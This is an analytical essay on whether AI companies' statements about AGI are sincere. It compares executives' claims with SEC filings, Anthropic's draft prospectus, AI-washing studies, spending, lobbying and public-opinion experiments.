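Companies now often mention AI in their filings, but they mention AGI far less. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) analysed more than 30,000 filings from over 7,000 companies and found that the share mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to more than 43% in the 2024 filings, though many of those disclosures were generic. *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* (2026), by the investment firm The Motley Fool, counted 29 companies that had used AGI language in filings between January 2023 and mid-October 2026.

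The count covers "AGI", "artificial general intelligence", "superintelligence" and two variants, and only where a company discusses its own risks, products, strategy, spending, investments or contracts. Of the 29 companies, 21 started using the terms this way after June 2025. Fourteen described AGI as an opportunity and six as a risk.

Of the 515 companies in the S&P 500 and Nasdaq-100, 437 mentioned AI in annual reports filed in 2026, but only Meta used AGI language. Most of the others don't build AI, so we can't learn anything from their silence about AGI. Alphabet's silence is more interesting, since its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said on a podcast in June 2025 that AGI was possible shortly after 2030. But an annual report mostly describes the current business, and a sincere company might well leave out something it expects in five years. Nvidia's next report will be a better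 test. The company files early in the year, so its 2026 report came before both of Huang's declarations. If he believes that AGI has arrived, the company should tell investors in its 2027 report.

The surplus of promise over risk is less surprising given that The Motley Fool included press releases that companies file with the SEC, which executives use to sound enthusiastic. In Meta's July 2025 earnings release, for example, Zuckerberg said he was "excited to build personal superintelligence for everyone in the world". This statement would probably count as puffery, and it is about as informative in a filing as it would be on social media.

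The choice of search terms may also distort the trend. Meta and Microsoft took up the word "superintelligence" in the second half of 2025, so part of the rise after June may reflect the word becoming fashionable. The count would also miss a company that expected something like AGI but called it "powerful AI", as Amodei does.

### What Anthropic told investors

A prospectus is the document a company gives investors when it sells shares to the public. It is a better test of sincerity than a speech because investors can sue over a material misstatement in the registration documents without proving that the company meant to deceive them. On 26 October 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had publicly filed its registration statement, which contains a draft prospectus. OpenAI had filed only a confidential draft by then, so outsiders cannot yet compare what Altman and Brockman say about AGI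 with what OpenAI tells shareholders. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expected the company to go public in 2027.

Anthropic's filing opens with a letter in which the founders call AI "one of the most consequential technologies in human history" (TechSpot, *Anthropic files to go public*, 2026). This matches Amodei's essays, but it is too vague to be grounds for a lawsuit. Parekh counted 94 pages of risks. They include AI systems acting on their own, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026).

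Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, offers the closest comparison between the filing and the leaders' public statements. He found that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most problems of controlling AI as ordinary engineering. In his view, Anthropic wants to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible, and it plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Amodei's January 2026 essay, by contrast, dwelt on the dangers.

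The law makes this contrast more puzzling. Companies usually list every risk they can think of, because investors can sue over one they left out. A company that thought AI might kill everyone would have had a legal excuse to write about it at length. Anthropic's lawyers may have decided to focus on risks to the shares, and thought human extinction would seem out of place beside a dispute with the Pentagon. Or the company may not have wanted to frighten buyers. Mowshowitz also worries a great deal about AI and may have expected more about extinction than most readers would. Still, Anthropic's emphasis changed with the audience in a way that suited the sale, as one would expect if its talk were strategic.

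Anthropic was bolder about its business plan. Mowshowitz says the plan centres on "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Many people who expect AGI think this process will make AI far more capable than humans. Anthropic's claim could attract investors who want enormous growth, but disappointed investors could also quote it in court. It is better evidence of what Anthropic's leaders expect than anything in Amodei's essays, even though Anthropic can make it without using the term "AGI".

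## Comparing words with spending, hiring and patents

Regulators pursue AI washing one firm at a time, while finance researchers look for it across hundreds or thousands of firms. They score what each firm says about AI, score what it does, and check whether the first score predicts the second. Their studies cover ordinary AI claims by listed companies, such as a manufacturer's claim that it is investing in machine learning. They don't test what OpenAI or Anthropic says about AGI, and the two main studies of talk and action deliberately exclude technology firms. Mainly the method carries over to AGI developers, along with its problems.

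Companies have a clear incentive to exaggerate. In April 2026, the shoe company Allbirds announced vague plans to move into AI, and its share price rose by about 600%, according to Katie Couric Media's *Companies Are Hyping AI the Same Way They Talked Up Sustainability*.

### How to score talk and action

In *AI Washing*, Li (2025) studied 721 US firms from 2016 to mid-2024. Each had discussed AI on at least one earnings call, the quarterly call in which executives address investors. Because the vocabulary kept changing, Li identified the 100 terms closest in meaning to "AI" in the executives' prepared remarks for each year. Li then used ChatGPT to review the relevant passages and kept only those about current, in-house investment that required staff with AI skills. A firm's "AI talk" score depends on how much of its remarks these terms take up. Its "AI walk" score is the share of its jobs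 that employees describe with AI terms on their résumés.

The walk score seems to capture real work. When a firm's score was higher by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores typically vary), the firm filed roughly 25% more AI patents in the next quarter. A one-standard-deviation increase in talk was associated with about 3% fewer patents.

Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, built more elaborate scores for about 2,300 firms on China's mainland exchanges from 2018 to mid-2025. They counted 142 AI terms in reports and investor presentations, then used an AI model that reads images to compare the slides with the text. The model gave an exaggeration score near 0 if a slide showed something specific, such as a model's design or measured accuracy, and near 1 if it paired grand claims with generic pictures. They multiplied the word score by one plus the exaggeration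 score, so exaggeration could double a firm's score. On 500 documents, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.81 with human readers' scores.

For action, they combined three measures with nearly equal weights:

- the share of a firm's new patents that are invention patents, which examiners check more thoroughly than other types
- new software, data and similar assets on its balance sheet, relative to revenue
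- the share of its pay that goes to technical research staff.

At least two of the index's components are not specific to AI. A battery maker that patented new cells and hired chemists would score well without using any AI. The index measures investment in technology in general, so it is a poor test of whether a firm told the truth about AI.

### Does talk predict action?

Firms that talk more than others also tend to act more later. In Li's data, more talk in one quarter was associated with a later "walk" (action) score up to 0.11 standard deviations higher. But large, rich firms do more of both, so this is weak evidence that firms kept their promises.

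A better test compares each firm with itself. For example, when a bank talks about AI more than usual, does it then hire more AI staff than usual? Li found no such link at any point in the following two years, and every estimate was within 0.005 standard deviations of zero. Wen and Guo also found no link over the following year, with estimates just as close to zero.

In Li's data from before 2019, however, firms that talked more about AI did go on to hire more, by about 0.04 to 0.06 standard deviations in six of the eight quarters tested. The link then faded, as cheap-talk theory would predict once firms began to benefit from talking about AI.

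There are reasons to be careful with Li's null result. A firm's AI workforce changes slowly, and differences between firms, together with a few other variables, account for 93% of the variation in the walk score, which leaves little for talk to predict. Counting only current investment also makes the test a bit unfair, since a firm that has already hired its AI team does not need to hire another. In a later conference poster on the same study, Li counted forward-looking plans instead and still found no link. Résumés are also partly talk, because employees write them and people who want a better job have their own reasons to mention AI.

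Wen and Guo found a larger gap among firms that were short of finance. When these firms talked more, their investment was lower three quarters later. This fits the idea that firms talk up AI because they need money, but the difference was a tiny 0.022 standard deviations. Wen and Guo also describe dividing firms into thirds by access to finance, yet each of the two groups they report contains exactly half the observations.

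They labelled a firm as AI washing if its talk was in the top 30% of its industry and its investment over the next four quarters was in the bottom half. 12.4% of their observations met this definition, which they take as a sign that AI washing is common. But if talk and investment were unrelated, 15% of observations would get the label (30% × 50%). The most talkative firms were therefore a little less likely than average to invest below their industry's median. Li's count is more convincing because it doesn't depend on rankings. Li found 246 cases between 2016 and mid-2022 in which a firm talked about its AI plans and then hired no AI staff for two years.

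### What exaggeration earns

Li found that a one-standard-deviation increase in talk raised a firm's share price by about 0.2% in the three days around an earnings call. Within a year, the gain became a 1.9% loss. An increase of the same size in AI staff made no difference at first but was associated with a 9.3% gain over twelve months. Li's earlier draft had put the long-run gain from AI staff at about 25%, so the size of these effects depends heavily on the definitions.

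Wen and Guo report the same pattern in China. More talk went with a gain of about 1.2% in the seven days around an earnings announcement. Among the firms they labelled as washing, more talk then went with a return about 7% lower over 180 days. (Their text describes a gain that lasts for months and a loss over six to twelve months, but these are the periods they tested.)

The later loss may have a cause other than exaggeration. The washing label depends on what a firm invested over the following year, which investors couldn't have known when they bought the shares. A firm whose main business is failing will probably cut investment and lose value even if everything it said about AI was true.

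Li's evidence on motive is more useful for judging AGI talk. Li compared firms whose chief executives' wealth depended most on the share price with firms whose chief executives had least at stake. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, AI talk rose by about 0.9 standard deviations more in the high-stakes group, while hiring rose by at most 0.07 more. This comparison isn't conclusive, because chief executives with a lot at stake often run larger firms, which may have had more to say about ChatGPT. But Li also found that firms talked up AI much more on calls held within a week of selling new shares, again without extra hiring. Investors rewarded this talk about seven times as much as they did at other times.

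That timing is hard to explain by belief alone. Researchers could run the same test by comparing what leaders say about AGI just before a funding round with what they say in other months. This would be difficult because the leading laboratories have been raising money almost continuously.

Wen and Guo also tested whether firms had a history of following fashions. The firms they labelled as washing had talked more than their industry peers about blockchain and the metaverse between 2017 and 2021, and had then built no business to match. An outsider can likewise check whether an AGI enthusiast was enthusiastic about each earlier fashion. People like Legg, who talked about AGI for years when it was unfashionable, do well on this test.

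### More reports of real use, but a smaller share

Counting words can also make firms look worse than they are. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (Karasan, November 2026) examines what companies were saying when they mentioned AI. It covers 33,064 filings by firms, including technology firms, that belonged to the S&P 500 at some point between 2017 and 2025. A keyword search found 26,279 usable passages about AI. Karasan counted a passage as *operational* only if it described the firm itself using a named kind of AI for a stated purpose, now or in a completed project. "We use machine learning to route customer requests" would count, but a plan to build such a system would not.

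Karasan distinguishes two things that can happen as AI talk grows. In *displacement*, general talk replaces reports of real use, so both the number of these reports and their share of the talk fall. In *dilution*, reports of real use become more common, but other talk grows faster, so only the reports' share falls.

| | 2017–2022 | 2023–2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI passages per 100 filings | 29.31 | 185.38 | 6.3 times |
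| Share that is operational | 25.76% | 13.45% | about half |
| Operational passages per 100 filings | 7.55 | 24.94 | 3.3 times |

The last row is the product of the other two. Firms wrote 6.32 times as many AI passages per filing, while the operational share fell to 13.45 / 25.76 = 0.522 of its earlier level. Operational passages per filing therefore rose to about 6.32 × 0.522 ≈ 3.3 times their earlier number, but were diluted by faster growth in other AI passages. A reader could conclude from the share alone that firms had less to report, or from the total number of passages that AI use had grown about twice as fast as firms reported.

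About 89% of the extra passages were outside the operational category. Most of the growth was in general statements, such as warnings about risk, and in passages that were hard to classify. The share of passages about plans hardly changed. Executives seem to promise more when they speak. A Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis analysis, reported in IT Brew's *Executives are increasingly talking up AI productivity on earnings calls*, found that about 95% of sentences linking AI to productivity on these calls were about the future, compared with 74% of other sentences about productivity.

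Karasan used a small language model to classify the passages and then audited 1,000 of them. The model had missed 43% of the operational passages, and only 81% of those it labelled operational really were, below the 85% minimum Karasan had set in advance. Karasan therefore used the audit to correct the estimates, which raised the overall operational share from 11.6% to 16.5%. The audit has problems too, since one person originally labelled the first 200 passages and a later AI-assisted review changed at least one label on 68 of them.

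The study also takes firms at their word. Presto's misleading claim about its drive-through system would have counted as a report of real use.

### What AGI developers spend

Hiring and patents are nearly useless for judging AGI developers. Almost every technical employee at OpenAI works on AI, so its walk score would be close to the maximum whether or not its leaders believed in AGI. Low visible activity can also mislead, because a laboratory that stops publishing its long-range research may be hiding it from rivals. In *Caught up in the AI rat race*, Ju (2025) asks whether competition leads firms to exaggerate their AI work or to play it down ("hushing").

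A good test of a company's talk about AGI is spending it would cut if it only wanted to sell AI products. Data centers aren't a good test, because they also earn money from ordinary products. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure and took in $16.3 billion in revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. Customers are paying for most of its computing, so it has cost investors fairly little.

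Anthropic's future commitments are a better guide to what its leaders expect. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calls the company a thriving business "with a $441 billion asterisk", while Mowshowitz puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in its third quarter, and at that rate the higher figure is about 12 years of revenue. Nobody who thought demand for AI was about to level off would commit to that. But a company could expect enormous demand for coding tools and office assistants without expecting AGI, and if the bet fails, investors and suppliers will bear much of the loss.

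OpenAI has spent more of its investors' money. Its spending in 2025 was $34 billion, against revenue of $13 billion, according to Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. About $19 billion went on research and development and nearly $6 billion on sales, marketing and other costs, according to 财联社's *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report. Research and development therefore cost almost one and a half times OpenAI's revenue. This is weaker evidence of a long-range aim than it would be in most industries, because an AI company has to keep developing new models to keep its customers. The $19 billion includes work on the next version of ChatGPT as well as any more speculative research.

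The projects a laboratory cuts may be more informative than its total spending. According to the same report, Altman told staff to concentrate on the chatbot, and OpenAI soon shelved several expensive side projects, including its video generator, Sora. When OpenAI introduced Sora in 2024, it described models that simulate the physical world as an important milestone on the way to AGI. OpenAI could have dropped Sora because the milestone stopped mattering once it cost too much, or because it was still sincerely pursuing AGI but had decided that video was the wrong route and wanted the chips for something else. To tell which, outsiders would need to know how OpenAI used the chips afterwards.

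The most useful figure would be the share of computing power that a laboratory gives to research with no planned product while it is short of chips. Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 chips and could earn $2 an hour from each. If it reserves a tenth of them for such research, it gives up 10,000 × $2 × 8,760 hours, or about $175 million in revenue a year. A company that only wanted to look ambitious might give up this revenue for a while to attract researchers, but it would be less likely to continue through a bad year, when customers were waiting and nobody outside knew about the research.

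### Safety staff, lost income and control

Hiring safety staff is also difficult to interpret as evidence that a company expects AGI, because much of their work protects current products. Any AI company has reason to employ people who stop a chatbot from giving dangerous medical advice. A company that expected only better chatbots would have less reason to employ people who study how to control a system much smarter than humans, because that work does little for this year's sales.

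In July 2023 OpenAI made a promise that outsiders could check. It pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligence. It dissolved the team in May 2024, and Jan Leike, who co-led it, said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. This is good evidence that safety research was a lower priority than OpenAI had implied. It isn't evidence that OpenAI didn't want to build AGI, since a laboratory can sincerely want to build it without taking enough care to control it.

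A laboratory could also give up income by slowing down. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators on its own but will adopt the other "Pacing the Frontier" measures only if the whole industry does. A company that makes such a conditional promise gives up very little income as long as its rivals refuse. But a company that sincerely feared AGI might make the same promise, because slowing down alone could hand the lead to a less careful rival.

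Rules about who controls a company can be more convincing than promises if outsiders can enforce them. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and help choose its board. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, the founders will largely run Anthropic through a special share and, together with employees, can overrule the trust. The trust takes over only once enough founders have left, so this arrangement constrains future leaders more than present ones. Founder control protects an expensive mission from impatient shareholders, so founders who believe in the mission would want it, but so would founders who simply want to stay in charge.

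Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it has to weigh shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Some investors may pay less for its shares as a result, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). At the $900 billion valuation that 财联社 reported in June, a 1% discount would be worth $9 billion. The duty should burden a purely commercial company more than a sincere one, as a costly signal requires, but it is loose enough that directors could justify most profitable decisions. A company can also give up the status, as Allbirds planned to do when it moved into AI.

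## Lobbying records and survey experiments: AGI as a political argument

AI companies also spend money on politics, and their requests to governments are often specific enough to show what they would gain. Critics make three claims about how AGI talk helps these companies politically. The distraction claim is that talk about future machines draws regulators away from the harm AI does now. The marketing claim is that warnings of extinction advertise how powerful the product is. The race claim is that companies bring up China to win subsidies or avoid regulation. These claims predict different behaviour, though people often call them all "hype". A company that wanted regulators to focus on extinction would probably welcome laws meant to prevent catastrophes, while one that used competition with China as its argument would probably oppose them for slowing American firms down.

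### Rules for future machines

The best-known version of the distraction claim is a 2023 editorial in Nature, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes as urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors thought that doom talk lets a small group of executives dominate the debate and encourages countries to race, which brings companies investment and weakens calls for regulation.

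*AGI Hype*, a forum post, turns this into an argument about incentives. If lawmakers write rules for AGI and AGI never arrives, the companies can sell ordinary AI with few restrictions. If AGI does arrive, today's business plans will probably stop making sense, so a company has little reason to plan for it. A company therefore does best by getting lawmakers to focus on AGI. The post accepts that nobody can prove what the companies intend.

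This argument works only if rules about catastrophe don't affect today's products. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have affected them by making companies run safety tests on their most powerful models before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website campaigning against the bill, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, although the industry should have welcomed it if it wanted lawmakers to concentrate on catastrophe. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems.

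Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, use Newsom's choices as evidence that politicians had not lost interest in present harms. They also doubt that extinction talk caused the boom in AI investment, since the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry. Executives dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy too, they add, and usually did it by playing risks down. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023.)

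Some of their evidence is out of date. They cite President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and job losses, but President Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term. This did remove a policy on present harms, though David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, defended the decision by pointing to competition from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Companies have also used the critics' argument, so dismissing predictions of doom can evidently suit a company, just as making them can. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems with AI deserved full attention and that he was sceptical of speculative predictions. Meta now spends more on federal lobbying than any other big technology company.

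### Testing distraction on the public

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim on ordinary people. Between February and June 2024, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part more than once. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

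Three groups of participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text. One group read about AI as an existential threat, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the style the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

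The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their ratings of its capacity to cause present harms did not fall, and in the first experiment they rose by 0.18. The only sign of distraction was in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for multiple hypotheses, this difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). The larger third experiment found no such drop.

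This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or job losses, but much weaker evidence about governments. People answering a survey can rate every harm as worrying, while a legislature has limited hours for hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly accepts the result for individuals but leaves open what happens to agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Researchers could study this by counting hearings, bills and enforcement staff for each kind of harm before and after the wave of warnings in 2023.

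### Extinction as advertising

Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, thinks warnings of AI catastrophe can be sincere and still serve as marketing. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, he writes, "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails." He was responding to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September. Coxon had written that AI developers sincerely think their work could wipe out humanity this decade, and that "this is not a marketing stunt". OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing enormous share sales, and investors who pay that much want the most powerful technology in history. Serazio calls the doom talk part of the sale, "intentional or not".

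With those three words he moves from a claim about motive to a claim about effect, which needs evidence that frightened people buy or invest more. His own research is evidence against that. He studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and the empowerment of entrepreneurs. If warnings of extinction sold subscriptions, some companies would presumably put them in their adverts. Investors are a likelier audience, but Anthropic's draft prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly, perhaps on lawyers' advice. Warnings that are hard to find in either the commercials or the prospectus can't account for most of the sales or investment.

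The warnings are also older than the products. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, eight years before ChatGPT, and Altman wrote to Musk about the danger before OpenAI existed. Marketing departments therefore did not invent the fear, though a company can take up an old warning because it has become useful.

Many people who warn about AGI have little or nothing to sell. Swoboda and colleagues note that academics, politicians and civil society figures signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk alongside chief executives. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google largely to criticise the industry freely. Coxon had just quit, although he may still own Anthropic shares. Their warnings don't show why Altman or Amodei gives similar ones, but they make it more plausible that an executive could reach the same view honestly.

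Another reply is that a company would be foolish to advertise in this way, because frightened voters want regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that people who see AI as a high risk are more supportive of regulating it. This is only a correlation, and people who like regulation may be quicker to see risks.

Experiments suggest that companies have less to fear from extinction talk than this reply assumes. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that extinction mobilised them least, in every demographic group. Risks to jobs and children worked best. In another experiment, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some of 2,440 American adults that AI able to replace workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only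 the 2060 date significantly increased worry about losing jobs, perhaps because people found it more believable. Support for retraining schemes or a basic income hardly changed with any of the dates. Extinction may therefore be a reasonable theme for a company that wants to sound powerful without provoking the public, but I know of no sign in the lobbying record that any company chose it for that reason.

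### The race with China

Transformer makes the race claim in most detail, drawing on a paper its writer produced with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. It traces how technology companies have used the idea of a race with China to seek military contracts, export controls and lighter regulation. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), says that the real race to AGI is mainly between American companies. The AI Now Institute likewise finds that people with industry motives have used the arms race since the mid-2010s mainly to resist regulation. (Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has close links with Anthropic.)

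The documents support this claim better than the other two. While the Trump administration was preparing its 2025 AI Action Plan, OpenAI submitted comments that mentioned China more than 30 times and in every policy proposal. It cited the race with China as a reason to build data centres faster, use more AI in government and loosen copyright restrictions on training data. Someone who sincerely feared China might make any one of these requests, but the national interest is very unlikely to require everything a company wants.

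Mark Zuckerberg was warning about Chinese competition long before he talked about superintelligence. In 2018, two years after jogging around Tiananmen Square as a stunt to court the Chinese government, he told the Senate that restricting technology such as facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors. In August 2026 he called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Since he had already made the same argument about facial recognition, it evidently doesn't depend on AGI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction" while working for an administration determined to win the AI race.

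Anthropic and Nvidia both want America to beat China, but they disagree about selling chips to China. Anthropic wants tighter export controls, which would hold back Chinese rivals. Nvidia, which would lose sales, calls the controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology. Each company's position serves its own interests, but Anthropic's also follows from what Amodei says about powerful AI. Nvidia's fits less well with Huang's announcements that AGI has arrived, because a government that believed him would have more reason to restrict Nvidia's chips.

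Voters seem less persuaded by talk of an AI race than politicians are. An early experiment, GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, found that most messages about an arms race hardly changed people's preferences, and the one exception reduced support for military investment in AI. Americans do like the idea of leading, according to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, but when Pew Research Center (2026) asked in June, only 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats called being the leader important. Asked to choose in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead.

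Wording affects the results of such polls. In *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll by the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the framing. Companies may not need to persuade voters, though. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer, describing Washington. None of these experiments tested officials or investors, and the closest evidence on investors is Li's work on share prices and ordinary AI talk.

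### What the money supports

Washington lobbyists earned a record of almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent 61% more on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any big technology firm, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

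These disclosures give amounts and broad topics but not the arguments lobbyists used, so the table sets them beside what four of the companies say elsewhere. The spending figures come from Issue One, a group that tracks lobbying. Altman's request to the Senate in May 2025 comes from *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), and Anthropic's lobbying topics come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

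| Company | Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 | What its leader says in public | What the company or its leader asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly $6 million | Superintelligence for everyone | Faster American innovation and slower foreign rivals |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million | Powerful AI may come soon and is dangerous | Export controls and AI safety standards |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million | AGI has arrived | Freedom to sell chips abroad |
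| OpenAI | $1.2 million | AGI is here or close | "Sensible regulation that does not slow us down" |

Election spending is far larger. AI companies, their leaders and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and similar groups before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections. Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, one of the biggest, which raised over $100 million. It backs candidates who favour a "pro-AI agenda" and opposes policies that it says would help China gain superiority.

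Anthropic has funded the side that favors regulation. It gave $40 million to the super PAC Public First Action while asking Congress for new guardrails on the industry, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). These rules would bind Anthropic too, but critics suspect that it wants them in order to shut out competitors. James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat, said that companies gain from regulation "because it hinders your competitors".

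Lewis could be right about small firms. If safety tests cost a hypothetical $20 million a year, Anthropic could easily pay, while a start-up might close. But Anthropic's main rivals, OpenAI, Google and Meta, could pay just as easily. If regulation mainly protected the largest companies, Brockman would have good reason to support it, yet he has helped to fund a campaign against it. Perhaps Anthropic already does much of the testing and expects new rules to cost its rivals more. The donation is also small for a company with $131 billion in hand, and it gives Anthropic a reputation for caution. The donation is moderately good evidence that Anthropic wants regulation, but weaker evidence that fear of AGI is the reason.

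On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed a White House accord on voluntary internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). That day Trump also ordered the government to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The companies got light regulation by projecting optimism, which is hard to square with the idea that they need to warn of doom to get it, although critics of AGI talk would expect the combination of grand language and no binding rules.

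### Effects and intentions

Even if a new experiment found that extinction headlines did make people forget about bias, that wouldn't show that companies warn about extinction for that purpose. Sincere warnings can have effects the speaker didn't intend. Hinton's and Yudkowsky's, for example, may have helped the industry by making its technology look more impressive.

A null result doesn't rule out deliberate distraction either. Companies pay for advertising campaigns that fail, and a lobbyist may care about forty senators whom no online survey will reach. Hoes and Gilardi's result makes deliberate distraction a little less likely, because a company that had tested the tactic on the public would probably have dropped it, but the company may never have tested it.

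Evidence of intention has to show what the speaker knew and wanted. One example would be a memo in which the speaker compared several messages and chose the one that made lawmakers lose interest in copyright. The closest case in the public record is from 2017, when Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

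That is one listener's judgement, but OpenAI's private records give it some support. Brockman's plan from that July included a possible "government project", and the competitor the founders worried about in their emails was Google's DeepMind. Altman may well have exaggerated the Chinese threat to get money. He could still have believed in AGI, since someone who expected to build it would have needed the billions even more.

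## Academic researchers: surveys, position papers and funding ties

Journalists often ask professors whether to believe what companies say about AGI, since professors usually have less money at stake. Many are doubtful. Businesses have "made these big investments, and they have to pay off", Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt says in Barfield's *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really coming* (2025). But academics have interests too, and some gain by rejecting AGI.

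### What academics gain by promoting or rejecting AGI

A professor who says that AGI is coming may find it easier to win grants, attract students and get into the newspapers. Companies may offer her a job, or investors may back her start-up. She may also need a company's computers, because universities can't afford to train the leading models. In a report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), 24 experienced researchers asked whether partnerships with industry would create too large a conflict of interest.

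Critics of AGI also get quoted and sell books. Bender and Hanna published *The AI Con* in May 2025, a month before their article on the myth of AGI. (Bostrom and Yudkowsky have sold plenty of books by warning about superintelligence, so this motive exists on both sides.)

Some critics also want money for a different kind of research. The chapter on reasoning in AAAI's report defends formal methods, which follow logical rules and can guarantee a correct answer. Only 23.7% of the researchers who answered AAAI's questions on reasoning thought it required a formal system and solver. The chapter's three chairs, who include specialists in formal methods, suggested that the field should do more to communicate the methods' success. They may be right about the methods, but they would also benefit if funders lost faith in chatbots. The same is true of Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who has long argued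 for building AI in a different way. TechSpot quotes him criticising "the vast investments in scaling".

Academics can also gain by avoiding a word. AI went through several "winters", when the field lost support after promising too much. According to AAAI, even many machine-learning researchers then avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence" and stressed the statistics in their work. This protected their reputations, so their choice of words was strategic in the same sense as a chief executive's boast.

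Skepticism still earned academics respect in 2025. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers that August and September for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. A professor told them that in academia, "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". A PhD student said that anyone who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI builds ever better AI, risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". If these accounts are typical, professors risked more than company employees by expressing belief in AGI, so their doing so was better evidence of sincerity. Ridicule would matter less, though, to someone who could leave for a much better-paid job at a laboratory.

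Another interviewee said academics couldn't discuss such ideas without losing "funding or something". But this person worked for a leading AI company, so the remark is only second-hand evidence about universities.

### What the surveys asked

Surveys show what a wider group of researchers thinks, but the results depend heavily on the wording and on who is asked. Older surveys were often tiny. According to Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, one at a 2009 AGI conference collected 21 replies on paper, and they weren't anonymous. Goertzel, who had popularised the term AGI, helped run the survey, and people who attend an AGI conference are unlikely to dismiss the idea.

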